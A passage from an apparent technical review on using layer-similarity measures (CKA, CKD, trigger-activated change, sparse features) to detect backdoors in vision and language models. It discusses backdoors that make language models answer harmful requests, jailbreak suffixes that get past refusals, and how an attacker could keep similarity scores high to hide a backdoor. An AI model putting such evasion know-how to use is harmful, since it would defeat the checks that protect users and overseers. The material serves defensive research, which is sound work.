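CKD is not normalised, so it detects uniform rescaling, which CKA misses. If we ignore the corrections and divide by $n^2$ as Xiong and colleagues do, CKD² in the four-row example is (8 + 328 − 80)/64 = 4 when the second neuron's output triples. When both neurons' outputs triple, CKD² is 8, while CKA is 1. A backdoor that doubled all the scales and shifts in a batch normalisation layer would change CKD at that layer. Rotations and constant shifts do not change CKD or CKA.

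A drawback of CKD² is that it has no upper limit and depends on the units of the activations. If the activations of both networks double, CKD² becomes 16 times as large, although the relation between the networks is the same. A value of 4 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, and a layer with large activations can have a higher CKD² than one that changed more in relative terms. An investigator can compare a suspect copy with benign copies at the same layer, but can't compare raw CKD values between layers. Xiong and colleagues do not argue that CKD is a better measure in general.

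### Permutation tests

Shuffling the inputs of one network many times, as in the test described for RSA, estimates the chance level of any score without a formula. This is called a permutation test. After *m* shuffles, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{m + 1}$$

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

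*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also turns the shuffled scores into a calibrated score. Let $\tau$ be the threshold that a score must exceed to be significant at the 0.05 level, which for 200 shuffles is the 191st smallest of all 201 scores, including the real one. The calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{score} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

The calibrated score is 0 for any similarity that chance could easily explain and 1 for a perfect match. The copy with a true CKA of 0.5 had a measured CKA of 0.94 with 100 inputs. The threshold from shuffling would be about 0.89 and the calibrated score about 0.49, which is close to the true value.

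The hypothesis in the paper's title is that neural networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity between vision and language models increased with the language models' capability. But more capable models are usually also wider and deeper, and both properties raise the score by chance. The self-comparisons account for the effect of width. Depth matters because researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows.

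The researchers repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of models with 1,024 images and captions. The ratio of neurons to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. If the neurons were independent, chance levels would range from 0.16 to 0.89. To calibrate the maximum score they reported, the researchers applied each shuffle to all layers at once and took the highest score again. The table gives the correlation between similarity and the language models' capability.

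| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure uses each input's ten nearest neighbours, so its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, at any width. This left little chance similarity for calibration to remove. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement that CKA measures. Much of the original trend in CKA came from model size.

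Shuffling is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. A probe set that contains each photograph twice, with and without a trigger, breaks this condition because the two versions are related. The researchers advise restricting the shuffles in such cases, for instance by moving related inputs as a block.

### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap can estimate how precise a score is, which a permutation test does not do. It redraws the inputs with replacement, as Schütt describes for RSA, and recomputes the score for each draw. The range of the middle 95% of scores from a thousand draws is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Xiong and colleagues recommend resampling both inputs and neurons to estimate the variance of CKD², but for a complete layer of an artificial network, it makes sense to resample only the inputs.

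Repeated inputs are a problem for CKA, as they are for RSA, because comparing an input with its duplicate is another self-comparison. In a resample of 100 inputs, an average of 99 off-diagonal entries in the Gram matrix compare duplicates, almost as many as the 100 diagonal entries that the correction removed. Including them would bring back nearly all of the bias, so the calculation has to skip them too.

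Xiong and colleagues also warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the true distance is at or near 0, and they suggest a permutation test or a modified bootstrap for testing whether it is exactly 0. A backdoored copy that was only lightly altered can be extremely close to its original on clean inputs, so an interval around that distance may be wrong even if the probe set is large.

### Chance is the wrong baseline for an attack

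Tests for chance-level similarity check whether two networks are related at all, and a fine-tuned copy will almost always pass when compared with its original, whether or not it has a backdoor. To study an attack, researchers need to know whether the attacked copy is less similar to the original than an unattacked copy would be. They can't learn this by shuffling inputs, because shuffling doesn't show how benign fine-tuning would have changed the network.

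For this question, the comparison scores have to come from benign copies instead of shuffles. The p-value formula still works, but it now counts the benign copies that score as low as the suspect or lower. With 19 benign copies, a suspect that scores below all of them has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. This assumes that the suspect, if benign, came from the same kind of fine-tuning as the copies.

Choosing a layer after seeing the scores creates the same problem as choosing the highest score among many pairs. If an investigator tests 12 layers separately at the 0.05 level and their scores vary independently, the probability of at least one false alarm is 46%. Scores of neighbouring layers usually move together, so the real probability would be lower, but still above 5%. To correct for this, the investigator can measure how far each layer's score falls below its benign average, find the largest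 drop in each benign copy, and compare the suspect's largest drop with those.

Debiasing still helps here, but it can't replace a larger probe set. If the suspect and the benign copies have similar participation ratios at a layer, the bias moves all their scores towards 1 by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. Debiasing changes scores of 0.99 and 0.94 to roughly 0.9 and 0.5, so an investigator won't dismiss the difference as negligible. But it increases the random error by the same factor as the difference, so a difference that was too noisy to detect with 100 inputs is still too noisy after the correction.

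## How ordinary fine-tuning changes the scores, layer by layer

Benign copies are the baseline for judging an attack. In most published comparisons, they score close to 1 in the early and middle layers and lower towards the output. The size of the drop depends on the training method, the learning rate and the task, often far more than on the random seed.

### Deeper layers change most

A network that learns a second task often gets worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) used CKA in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* to find where in the network this happens. They trained image networks of three architectures on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then on the other five, and compared the activations before and after the second round. The activations had changed a great deal in the higher layers but hardly at all in the lower ones.

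CKA could not show that these changes caused the forgetting, so the researchers also intervened on the layers. Freezing the lowest layers during the second round barely changed accuracy on the second task, so learning that task did not require changing them. Restoring the old weights in the highest layers afterwards raised accuracy on the first task considerably, and much more than restoring them in the lowest layers.

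Two common remedies for forgetting, replaying old examples during training and penalising changes to the weights, both kept the higher layers' CKA scores closer to 1. But Ramasesh and colleagues also describe a remedy that works however much the higher layers change, so a low score in those layers does not always mean that the network has forgotten something.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in BERT. They used a form of RSA with cosine similarity and Pearson correlation on 5,000 tokens. Fine-tuning BERT to answer questions about a passage, or to judge whether one sentence follows from another, mainly changed the top few of its 12 layers. Fine-tuning it to analyse grammar changed it from about layer 5 upwards. They trained the grammar model for 20 epochs (passes through the data), whereas people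 usually fine-tune BERT for a few, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

The changes were also smaller on sentences unlike those used for fine-tuning, so a benign profile depends on whether the probe set resembles the fine-tuning data. An attacked copy and its control must therefore be scored on the same probe set.

Even the layers that change most keep much of their original structure. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) reports a Pearson correlation above 0.5 between the original and fine-tuned representations in BERT's higher layers. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) used CKA on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, and found that copies fine-tuned for the same task from different random restarts had similar later layers. So benign copies can differ from the original model and still resemble each other.

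Changing the weights of layer 2 alters the activations of every later layer, even if their own weights stay the same, but doesn't affect earlier layers. Differences can therefore build up with depth even if training changes all layers equally, so scores that fall towards the output do not prove that the later weights changed more.

### Profiles of large language models

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with versions that their developers had fine-tuned on example answers to follow instructions. The models were Mistral-7B and four sizes of OLMo2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The average activation also moved sharply in the last few layers, but CKA cannot detect this because centring subtracts the average.

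The researchers also fine-tuned the models on another dataset and measured how far the attention weights moved. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the distance was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last. Differences that build up through the layers therefore only partly explain the pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest near the output and weakens as it passes back through the network.

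These late changes had little effect on accuracy in a broad knowledge test. It dropped by 0.002 when the researchers put the fine-tuned weights into the last fifth of the original 13-billion-parameter model. Instruction tuning isn't meant to add much knowledge, though, so a test of how well the model follows instructions might have shown a larger effect.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on six datasets for sentiment, question answering and translation. For all of them, CKA changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The researchers also estimated how much each connection inside a model contributed to its task by calculating the effect of replacing its signal with one from a corrupted input. The important connections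 clustered in a few layers, often not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. So the layer with the lowest CKA score may not be where the new behaviour comes from.

Part of the drop in the last layers may come from a few very large dimensions. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned four language models to give harmful medical advice. In the three larger models, linear CKA was lowest at the last layer. When the researchers rescaled every dimension to the same variance and recomputed CKA, the lowest score moved to layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 15 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, but stayed at the last layer in Qwen2.5-14B. Zhao and colleagues did not rescale the dimensions, so the late drop in their profiles might also shrink or move if they did.

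Middle layers can also change while their scores stay high. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that a language model's activations before and after fine-tuning had a very high cosine similarity. Chopra then passed both sets through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and the features differed clearly. Some of that difference may come from the autoencoder, which had learned its dictionary from the original model and might describe the fine-tuned model's activations less well.

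### Predicting which layers will change

*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* tries to identify the layers most prone to change during fine-tuning, using only the original model. The method computes CKA between each layer and the next and looks for dips in the score, called change points. If the scores between five successive layers were 0.99, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99, the change point would lie between the third layer and the fourth.

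To check these predictions, the researchers fine-tuned the models and then restored the original weights in individual layers. The more the error rose, the more the fine-tuned model relied on the change to that layer. Across five language models, the layers that mattered most tended to be at the change points, and they were the same for different tasks. Fine-tuning only these layers also reduced the error more than fine-tuning others. The prediction failed for a base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Its correlation was close to zero.

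This test measures how much the fine-tuned model relies on a layer's new weights, while a layer profile measures how much the activations changed, so the two may identify different layers. Where the prediction works, an investigator can use it to see which layers benign fine-tuning is likely to change. A low score at one of those layers is weaker evidence of an attack than the same score elsewhere.

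### Training method, learning rate and data

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. A matrix *W* becomes

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where *B* has only *r* columns, *A* has only *r* rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 768 by 768, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers, while LoRA with *r* = 8 adjusts 12,288.

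Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, compared the two methods on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, so it can classify images into categories it never trained on. Xia fine-tuned its image encoder on satellite images, pet breeds, textures and traffic signs, using four learning rates and three random seeds, and averaged CKA over the encoder's 12 blocks. For each task and method, the table uses the learning rate that gave the best validation accuracy. The last column is the share of CLIP's original CIFAR-100 accuracy that the fine-tuned model retained.

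| Task | Method | Learning rate | CKA, mean ± standard deviation | Task accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Full | 0.00001 | 0.802 ± 0.015 | 97.2% | 41.2% |
| Satellite images | LoRA | 0.0001 | 0.900 ± 0.004 | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Pet breeds | Full | 0.00003 | 0.676 ± 0.024 | 88.3% | 21.8% |
| Pet breeds | LoRA | 0.0001 | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 89.9% | 97.7% |
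| Textures | Full | 0.00001 | 0.743 ± 0.005 | 71.8% | 21.4% |
| Textures | LoRA | 0.0001 | 0.945 ± 0.004 | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | Full | 0.00003 | 0.711 ± 0.007 | 94.6% | 7.0% |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 0.0001 | 0.876 ± 0.002 | 80.8% | 67.2% |

Changing the fine-tuning method changed CKA by 0.10 to 0.26, while the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.024. If an investigator judged a fully fine-tuned copy of the pet-breed model using only LoRA copies as controls, its score would be about 65 standard deviations below their average, even though nobody had attacked it.

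Higher learning rates generally caused more forgetting. For full fine-tuning on satellite images, the share of CIFAR-100 accuracy retained fell from 55.0% at the lowest rate to 3.7% at the highest. Across the 48 runs on satellite images and pets, CKA had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with retained accuracy. CKA can therefore track behaviour well when fine-tuning damages a broad ability, which is different from planting a narrow behaviour and leaving the rest intact.

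CKA predicted the final loss almost as well after the first of six epochs as it did after the last, because later training hardly changed the order of the runs. The learning rate was near its peak in the first epoch and then decayed, and 40% of the median run's total weight change happened in that epoch. Extra steps late in such a schedule may therefore matter less than the same number early on.

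Xia's chosen LoRA runs used higher learning rates than the full fine-tuning runs, so lower rates don't explain LoRA's higher scores. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compared the two methods at equal rates, although it measured how widely the model spreads its attention over an image rather than CKA. On pet breeds, at a learning rate of 0.00005, the spread in the last layer fell by 20.3% with full fine-tuning and by 11.5% with LoRA.

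The task also affects which layers change. *SliceFine* (2025) fine-tunes only a slice of each weight matrix and reports CKA for slices of different sizes. CKA stayed high in the final layer for paraphrase recognition, even with the largest slices, but for judging sentiment or grammatical correctness, larger slices lowered CKA, mostly in the upper layers.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined models that control robots from images and instructions. Four copies fine-tuned on different sets of tasks had cosine similarities of 0.973 to 0.992 in the last layer and at least 0.998 in the middle. Switching the output from discrete commands to continuous ones altered the late layers more than switching datasets did.

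### Tracing a model's descent

CKA can also help show whether one language model derives from another, for instance when a developer suspects that a competitor has fine-tuned its model without permission. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) feeds both models the same 200 texts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and compares the activations.

With Llama-2-7B as the original, the average score over all pairs of layers was 0.96 for derived models and 0.24 for unrelated ones. At layer 18, the averages were 0.997 and 0.22. The researchers used layer 18 for further tests, which included models fine-tuned on very different amounts of text.

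| Derived model | Fine-tuning data, in tokens | CKA at layer 18 | Cosine similarity of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.9979 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.0250 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.0127 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.0105 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.0098 |

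The sudden drop in the last column probably reflects misaligned weights much more than how far the weights moved. This method flattens all the weights into one list, so adding a single token to a model's vocabulary would shift many later weights out of position. Another measure, based on the weights of the last two layers, still gave 0.9994 for WizardMath. A Spearman correlation over the whole list would have the same alignment problem, but comparing matching layers separately avoids it.

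REEF was less reliable in a later test. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) applied it to 34 models to identify a derived model's parent among several candidates. The correct parent ranked first in 15 of 22 cases and among the top three in 21. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.816 at layer 18, much lower than any score in the Llama table. A threshold chosen for one family of models may therefore not suit another.

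Fine-tuning changes CKA scores little, so CKA is useful for tracing descent but less suitable for detecting an attack. Training Code Llama on 500 billion tokens, mostly of program code, lowered its score by only about 0.005. A backdoor can be a much smaller change. The trigger in the earlier example, which added 10 to one neuron's output, gave a CKA of 0.997 when 0.3% of the probe inputs contained it. That score is within the range of the benign models in the table. A test for an attack may therefore have to distinguish 0.997 from 0.998, whereas a test of descent only has to distinguish scores near 0.99 from scores near 0.2.

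Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by fine-tuning a model to lower its CKA with the original, but this badly damaged the model's general abilities. Someone hiding a backdoor would instead want a high CKA, which a lightly fine-tuned copy usually has already.

### The matched control

Kadir and colleagues' study lacked a control set of benign copies made from the same original as the attacked ones and trained with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Training should also adjust the same weights in both sets.

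The control's training data should differ from the attacker's only in what makes the latter an attack. If the attacker's data includes stop signs with a yellow square, labelled as speed limits, the control can include the same photographs with the correct label. Both copies of the network are then trained on yellow squares, but only the attacked copy learns the wrong response to them. If the control had no yellow squares, a difference in the scores could come from the attacked copy learning to recognise an unfamiliar object.

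Ciaperoni and colleagues used a similar control for their models that gave harmful medical advice, a "placebo" copy trained on correct advice with the same LoRA settings. Before fine-tuning, the smallest model recommended urgent care for 29% of prompts describing emergencies. Training on harmful advice lowered this share significantly, while the placebo's share did not change significantly. Putting the original model's activations back into the harmful copy at the third-to-last layer raised its share of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 percentage points, but the same change to the placebo had no significant effect.

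The third-to-last layer was also where the harmful copy had its lowest CKA, but the researchers report layer profiles only for the harmful copies. The placebo might have had its lowest score there too, since benign fine-tuning tends to change late layers most. The intervention is better evidence than the low CKA score that this layer matters to the harmful behaviour.

The harmful copy's profile was stable, with a correlation of 0.99 between three training seeds. The profiles therefore had the same shape, but their levels could still differ. For example, the profiles 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.98, 0.94, 0.80 have a correlation of 1, although every drop from 1 is twice as large in the second. To compare an attack with its control, researchers need the spread of the scores across seeds at each layer.

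Three seeds give only a rough estimate of that spread. If scores follow a normal distribution and three copies have a standard deviation of 0.004, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.002 to 0.025. A gap of 0.02 between attacked and benign copies could then be anywhere from less than one standard deviation to about ten.

With more copies, a study can detect an average difference that is too small to identify every attacked copy. Suppose five benign copies score 0.955, 0.958, 0.960, 0.962 and 0.965 at one layer, and five attacked copies score 0.948, 0.949, 0.951, 0.955 and 0.957. The averages are 0.960 and 0.952, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the attack probably lowers the score at this layer. But two of the attacked copies score within the benign range, and a defender who had only one of those two could not identify it as attacked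 from this score.

Researchers should also compare the attacked and benign copies directly, because two copies can have identical profiles even though they changed in different ways. In the four-row example, tripling only the first or only the second neuron's output gives a CKA of 0.78 with the original, but the CKA between these two altered copies is only 72/328, or 0.22. If benign copies resemble each other as closely as the ALBERT and robot-control results suggest, an attacked copy that changed differently might stand out more in a comparison with them than in one with the original.

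A defender often doesn't know how a suspect model's supplier trained it. The benign copies then have to cover a range of plausible methods and learning rates, which widens the spread of their scores and can hide an attack. The distance between the suspect's weights and the original's roughly indicates how much training took place, but it isn't enough to choose which benign copies to compare against. In Xia's experiments, fine-tuning only CLIP's last block at a high learning rate moved the weights further than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, yet the copy retained 83.8% of its CIFAR-100 accuracy, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning. The defender should therefore also check which layers' weights changed, and choose benign copies in which the same layers changed by similar amounts.

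## Layer comparison in the study and detection of backdoors

A defender who wants to compare a suspect copy of a model with benign copies usually has to train the benign copies first. Federated learning can supply them automatically, because a central server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals, for training. Each client trains the model on its own private data and sends back only the new weights. The server averages these weights to get the next global model, then starts another round.

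All the models that clients return to the server in a round started from the same weights. If most clients are honest, most of these models are benign, and a tampered one may stand out when the models are compared. The server needs a check like this because it never sees the clients' data.

### Filtering clients in federated learning

*FedCC* (Jeong, Son and colleagues, 2022) uses CKA to identify malicious clients. The server computes CKA with an RBF kernel between the global model's weights and each client's in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. It then uses k-means clustering to split the clients into two groups by their CKA scores, and treats the larger group as honest.

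The algorithm compares weights, as Kadir and colleagues did, although the paper calls them "representations". A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that the layers give similar outputs.

For the penultimate layer, the server averages only the models in the larger group. For all other layers, it averages every client's weights, giving clients with higher CKA scores slightly more influence. If nine honest clients score 0.95 and an attacker scores 0.80, the attacker's share of the average is 0.80/9.35, or 8.6%, compared with 10% under plain averaging. An attacker excluded from the penultimate layer therefore keeps most of its influence on the other layers.

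The researchers tested four attacks with ten clients. Two aim to ruin the global model's accuracy by defeating averaging rules: Krum, which keeps the model closest to its neighbours, and the median of each weight. In the third, a single client trains on one mislabelled image and magnifies its update so that averaging doesn't dilute it. The fourth is a backdoor whose trigger is split between several clients. The table gives the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. With uneven data, each client has a different mix of classes.

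| Attack | Malicious clients | Data | Plain averaging | Best other defence | FedCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Krum | 3 | Uneven | 33.7 | 41.9 | 52.1 |
| Against Krum | 3 | Even | 49.7 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Against the median | 3 | Uneven | 10.0 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Against the median | 3 | Even | 9.5 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| One mislabelled image | 1 | Uneven | 36.2 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| One mislabelled image | 1 | Even | 64.7 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
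| Split trigger | 4 | Uneven | 38.6 | 51.5 | 52.3 |
| Split trigger | 4 | Even | 10.0 | 56.7 | 58.0 |

FedCC came first in every row, usually by less than three points. No other defence came second in every row, so FedCC's main advantage is consistency.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a backdoor survived. In the mislabelled-image attack, which has no trigger, FedCC reduced the global model's probability for the attacker's label almost to zero. For the split-trigger attack with uneven data, Jeong and colleagues leave out this probability because it fluctuated a lot. The evidence that FedCC stops triggered backdoors is therefore weaker than the table suggests.

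They also replaced kernel CKA with other measures. Linear CKA failed against the attack on the median, with 10.0% accuracy on even data, no better than guessing among ten classes. Kernel CKA reached 69.2% and Euclidean distance 69.1%. Kernel CKA always gave the highest accuracy, but it was not always best at removing the planted label. On uneven data, the probability of that label was 0.012 with kernel CKA and 0.0015 with Euclidean distance.

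It's also unclear what the scores detected. Malicious clients trained for six passes through their data per round, and honest clients for three. Longer training and magnifying an update both move the weights further. An honest client that trained for six passes might also have ended up in the smaller group. Giving every client the same number of passes would have removed this difference.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the clients in a round are malicious. In tests with 100 clients, the researchers fixed the malicious share at exactly 30% of participating clients. A server that drew ten clients at random from a pool with 30 attackers would get six or more attackers in about 4% of rounds, and exactly five in another 10%. If the two groups separated perfectly in a round with six attackers, FedCC would keep the attackers and discard the honest clients. K-means also produces two groups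 when every client is honest, so some honest clients have no influence on the penultimate layer in every round.

A customer who outsources training can compare models from different suppliers in a similar way. *Lie Detector* does this with independent suppliers and reports that CKA stays stable across the layers of clean models but falls in the deeper layers of backdoored ones. The largest drop was at the fourth layer, by 0.427 in a ResNet-18 and 0.314 in CLIP. Benign fine-tuning often lowers CKA in late layers too, so the drop would be weak evidence of a backdoor if CKA had not stayed stable in the clean models. The method also assumes that the suppliers have not planted the same backdoor.

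### Whether measures of stealth agree

Papers that introduce a new attack often call it stealthy because it barely changes one measure. Tajalli and colleagues tested whether such measures can substitute for each other. They grouped the measures into three "spaces". Input measures record how much the trigger changes an image. Feature measures record how far triggered and clean images separate in the activations of the penultimate layer. Parameter measures are used to find channels that respond unusually strongly to the trigger or could have an unusually large effect on later layers.

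The main comparison covers 76 backdoored ResNet18 networks that differ in attack, dataset and share of poisoned training images. The researchers ranked the networks within each dataset on each measure, then averaged the ranks for each attack. In the table, 0 is the smallest trace and 1 is the largest.

| Attack | How it works | Inputs | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a small patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
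| BppAttack | Slightly coarsens the colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Adap-Patch | Tries to keep triggered images among clean ones | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Grond | Tries to avoid unusually sensitive channels | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFBA | Edits one channel per layer of a trained network | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack left the smallest trace in all three spaces. BppAttack, for example, is the hardest to see in the image but among the easiest to find in the weights.

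Spearman correlation here compares two measures by their values for the same 76 networks, unlike in a layer comparison. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures rank the networks identically. The researchers reversed some scales so that a larger value always meant a larger trace. They then averaged the correlations over all pairs of measures from the same two spaces.

The confidence intervals come from resampling whole attacks, because networks with the same attack are not independent. The last column leaves out 15 networks in which the attack success rate was below 60%.

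| Spaces compared | All 76 networks | ASR of at least 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with inputs | 0.66 (0.43 to 0.80) | 0.69 (0.43 to 0.82) |
| Features with features | 0.57 (0.42 to 0.65) | 0.44 (0.29 to 0.54) |
| Parameters with parameters | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.52) | 0.24 (−0.06 to 0.50) |
| Inputs with features | −0.11 (−0.41 to 0.24) | −0.11 (−0.43 to 0.24) |
| Inputs with parameters | −0.24 (−0.41 to 0.07) | −0.32 (−0.51 to 0.05) |
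| Features with parameters | 0.35 (0.20 to 0.49) | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.43) |

Only the feature and parameter measures agree across spaces, and they agree weakly. If the values were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.35 would mean that two measures order a random pair of networks the same way about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of that agreement may come from attacks that failed. A backdoor that the network failed to learn leaves little trace anywhere, so every measure ranks it low. For example, two failed attacks might get ranks 1 and 2 from both measures, while four working attacks get ranks 3, 4, 5, 6 from one measure and 4, 6, 3, 5 from the other. The correlation would then be 0.71 for all six attacks but exactly 0 for the four that work. In the study, leaving out the weak attacks lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.29, which fits this explanation, but the drop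 is small compared with the width of the intervals.

CKA was not among the measures, but the result still limits what can be concluded from a layer score. CKA on activations describes features, and a Spearman correlation between weights describes parameters. A score of 0.99 from either means that an attack changed one layer only slightly in one respect. Neither such a score nor an invisible trigger is enough to make an attack stealthy.

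### Measuring the trigger's effect directly

Someone who knows the trigger can measure what it does inside the suspect model instead of how far that model has moved from its original. The usual quantity is the trigger-activated change (TAC). *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* computes it at layer $\ell$ of a language model as

$$\text{TAC}_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_\ell(x_i') - h_\ell(x_i)\big)$$

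where $h_\ell$ is the layer's activation vector, $x_i$ is a clean prompt and $x_i'$ is the same prompt with the trigger.

In the earlier example of a trigger that adds 10 to one neuron's output, TAC is a vector with one entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere. TAC therefore measures the uniform shift that CKA misses when every probe input contains the trigger.

However, TAC can miss changes that CKA detects. If the trigger raised the neuron's output by 10 on a random half of the inputs and lowered it by 10 on the other half, TAC would be about 0, but CKA would fall to 0.10 on a probe set of only triggered inputs. Tajalli and colleagues use a version of TAC that takes the length of each change before averaging, which gives 10 in both cases but loses the direction of the change.

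The direction of the TAC shows whether different backdoors have similar effects. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compares pairs of planted backdoors that make a language model answer harmful requests. The triggers were inserted words, a style such as biblical or Shakespearean, or a sentence structure. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity between the TACs was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types.

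Similar answers could by themselves produce similar activations, so two checks tested for this. In the first, two triggers led to clearly different answers in only four of 99 prompts, and the TACs were still similar in those four. The second used a jailbreak suffix, a string of text that gets past a model's refusals without any backdoor. In 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers produced nearly the same answer, the two backdoors' TACs resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's. These samples are small, and each pair of backdoors was in the same model. Training them together may have encouraged them to share a mechanism, so two separately attacked copies might be less alike.

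The defence built on this finding supports it more strongly. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the ASR of an unknown backdoor from 84% to 1% for an inserted string, from 93% to 7% for Shakespearean style and from 78% to 2% for a sentence structure. Training on refusals without the dummy trigger left ASRs of 58%, 88% and 24%, so extra refusal training can't explain the whole effect. But a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user barely weakened one that produced harmful answers. The shared mechanism seems to depend on the attack's purpose, which the defender has to guess.

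### Removing a direction from a vision transformer

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, compute the same average difference for image models and then test whether the backdoor depends on it. A transformer passes a running vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to it. With $r$ as the average difference scaled to length 1, the researchers change each weight matrix that writes to this vector to

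$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r r^\top W$$

so that no layer can write anything in the direction $r$. If $r$ is (1, 0) and a layer would have added (3, 4), it now adds (0, 4).

Across 33 backdoored models, this lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, up from 2.1%. The method clearly failed only on CIFAR-100, against an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image. Adding the direction to clean images sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's class.

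The direction also shows where in the network a trigger takes effect. Vision transformers collect information about the whole image in a special token, which they use for the final prediction. Karayalçin and colleagues found that the backdoor direction reached this token in an earlier layer for subtle triggers spread over the image than for fixed patterns. The layer was similar when the same attack was used on different datasets. For one subtle trigger, it was layer 5 or 6 of 12. If that holds more widely, the layer at which a backdoor acts depends more on the type of trigger than on the training data.

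### Comparing sparse features between two models

Mahmoud and colleagues give the original and the backdoored copy the same triggered prompts. They then use a sparse autoencoder to split each activation vector into features. With $z_i$ as the strength of feature *i*, they calculate

$$\Delta_i = \text{average of } \big(z_i^{\text{copy}} - z_i^{\text{original}}\big)$$

over the triggered prompts, and keep the ten features that shift most.

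For the language model Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder has about 65,000 features. Five of them appeared in the top-ten lists of at least two of three backdoors with different purposes. This overlap can't be due to chance, but it might be due to fine-tuning. A feature whose activation rises from 1 to 3 on every prompt has a shift of 2 even if it is unrelated to the trigger. Subtracting the shift on clean prompts would remove this effect, and benign fine-tuned copies would show whether the same features shift in any fine-tuning.

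The researchers instead tested the features by strengthening or weakening them. Weakening one feature reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for one that makes it give harmful advice to users from a particular country. The researchers had chosen the features without using either backdoor. Strengthening another feature produced the sentiment error on 89% of clean prompts. These are causal effects, but no single feature controlled every backdoor. When the attacker planted the sentiment error by editing weights instead of fine-tuning, the largest reduction was only 42%.

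They also trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts from the features of one backdoor and applied it unchanged to other backdoors. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one (0.5 for guessing).

| Model | Best single feature | Feature classifier | Average difference in activations | Direction from the weight difference |
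|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.822 | 0.784 | 0.651 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.466 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.391 |
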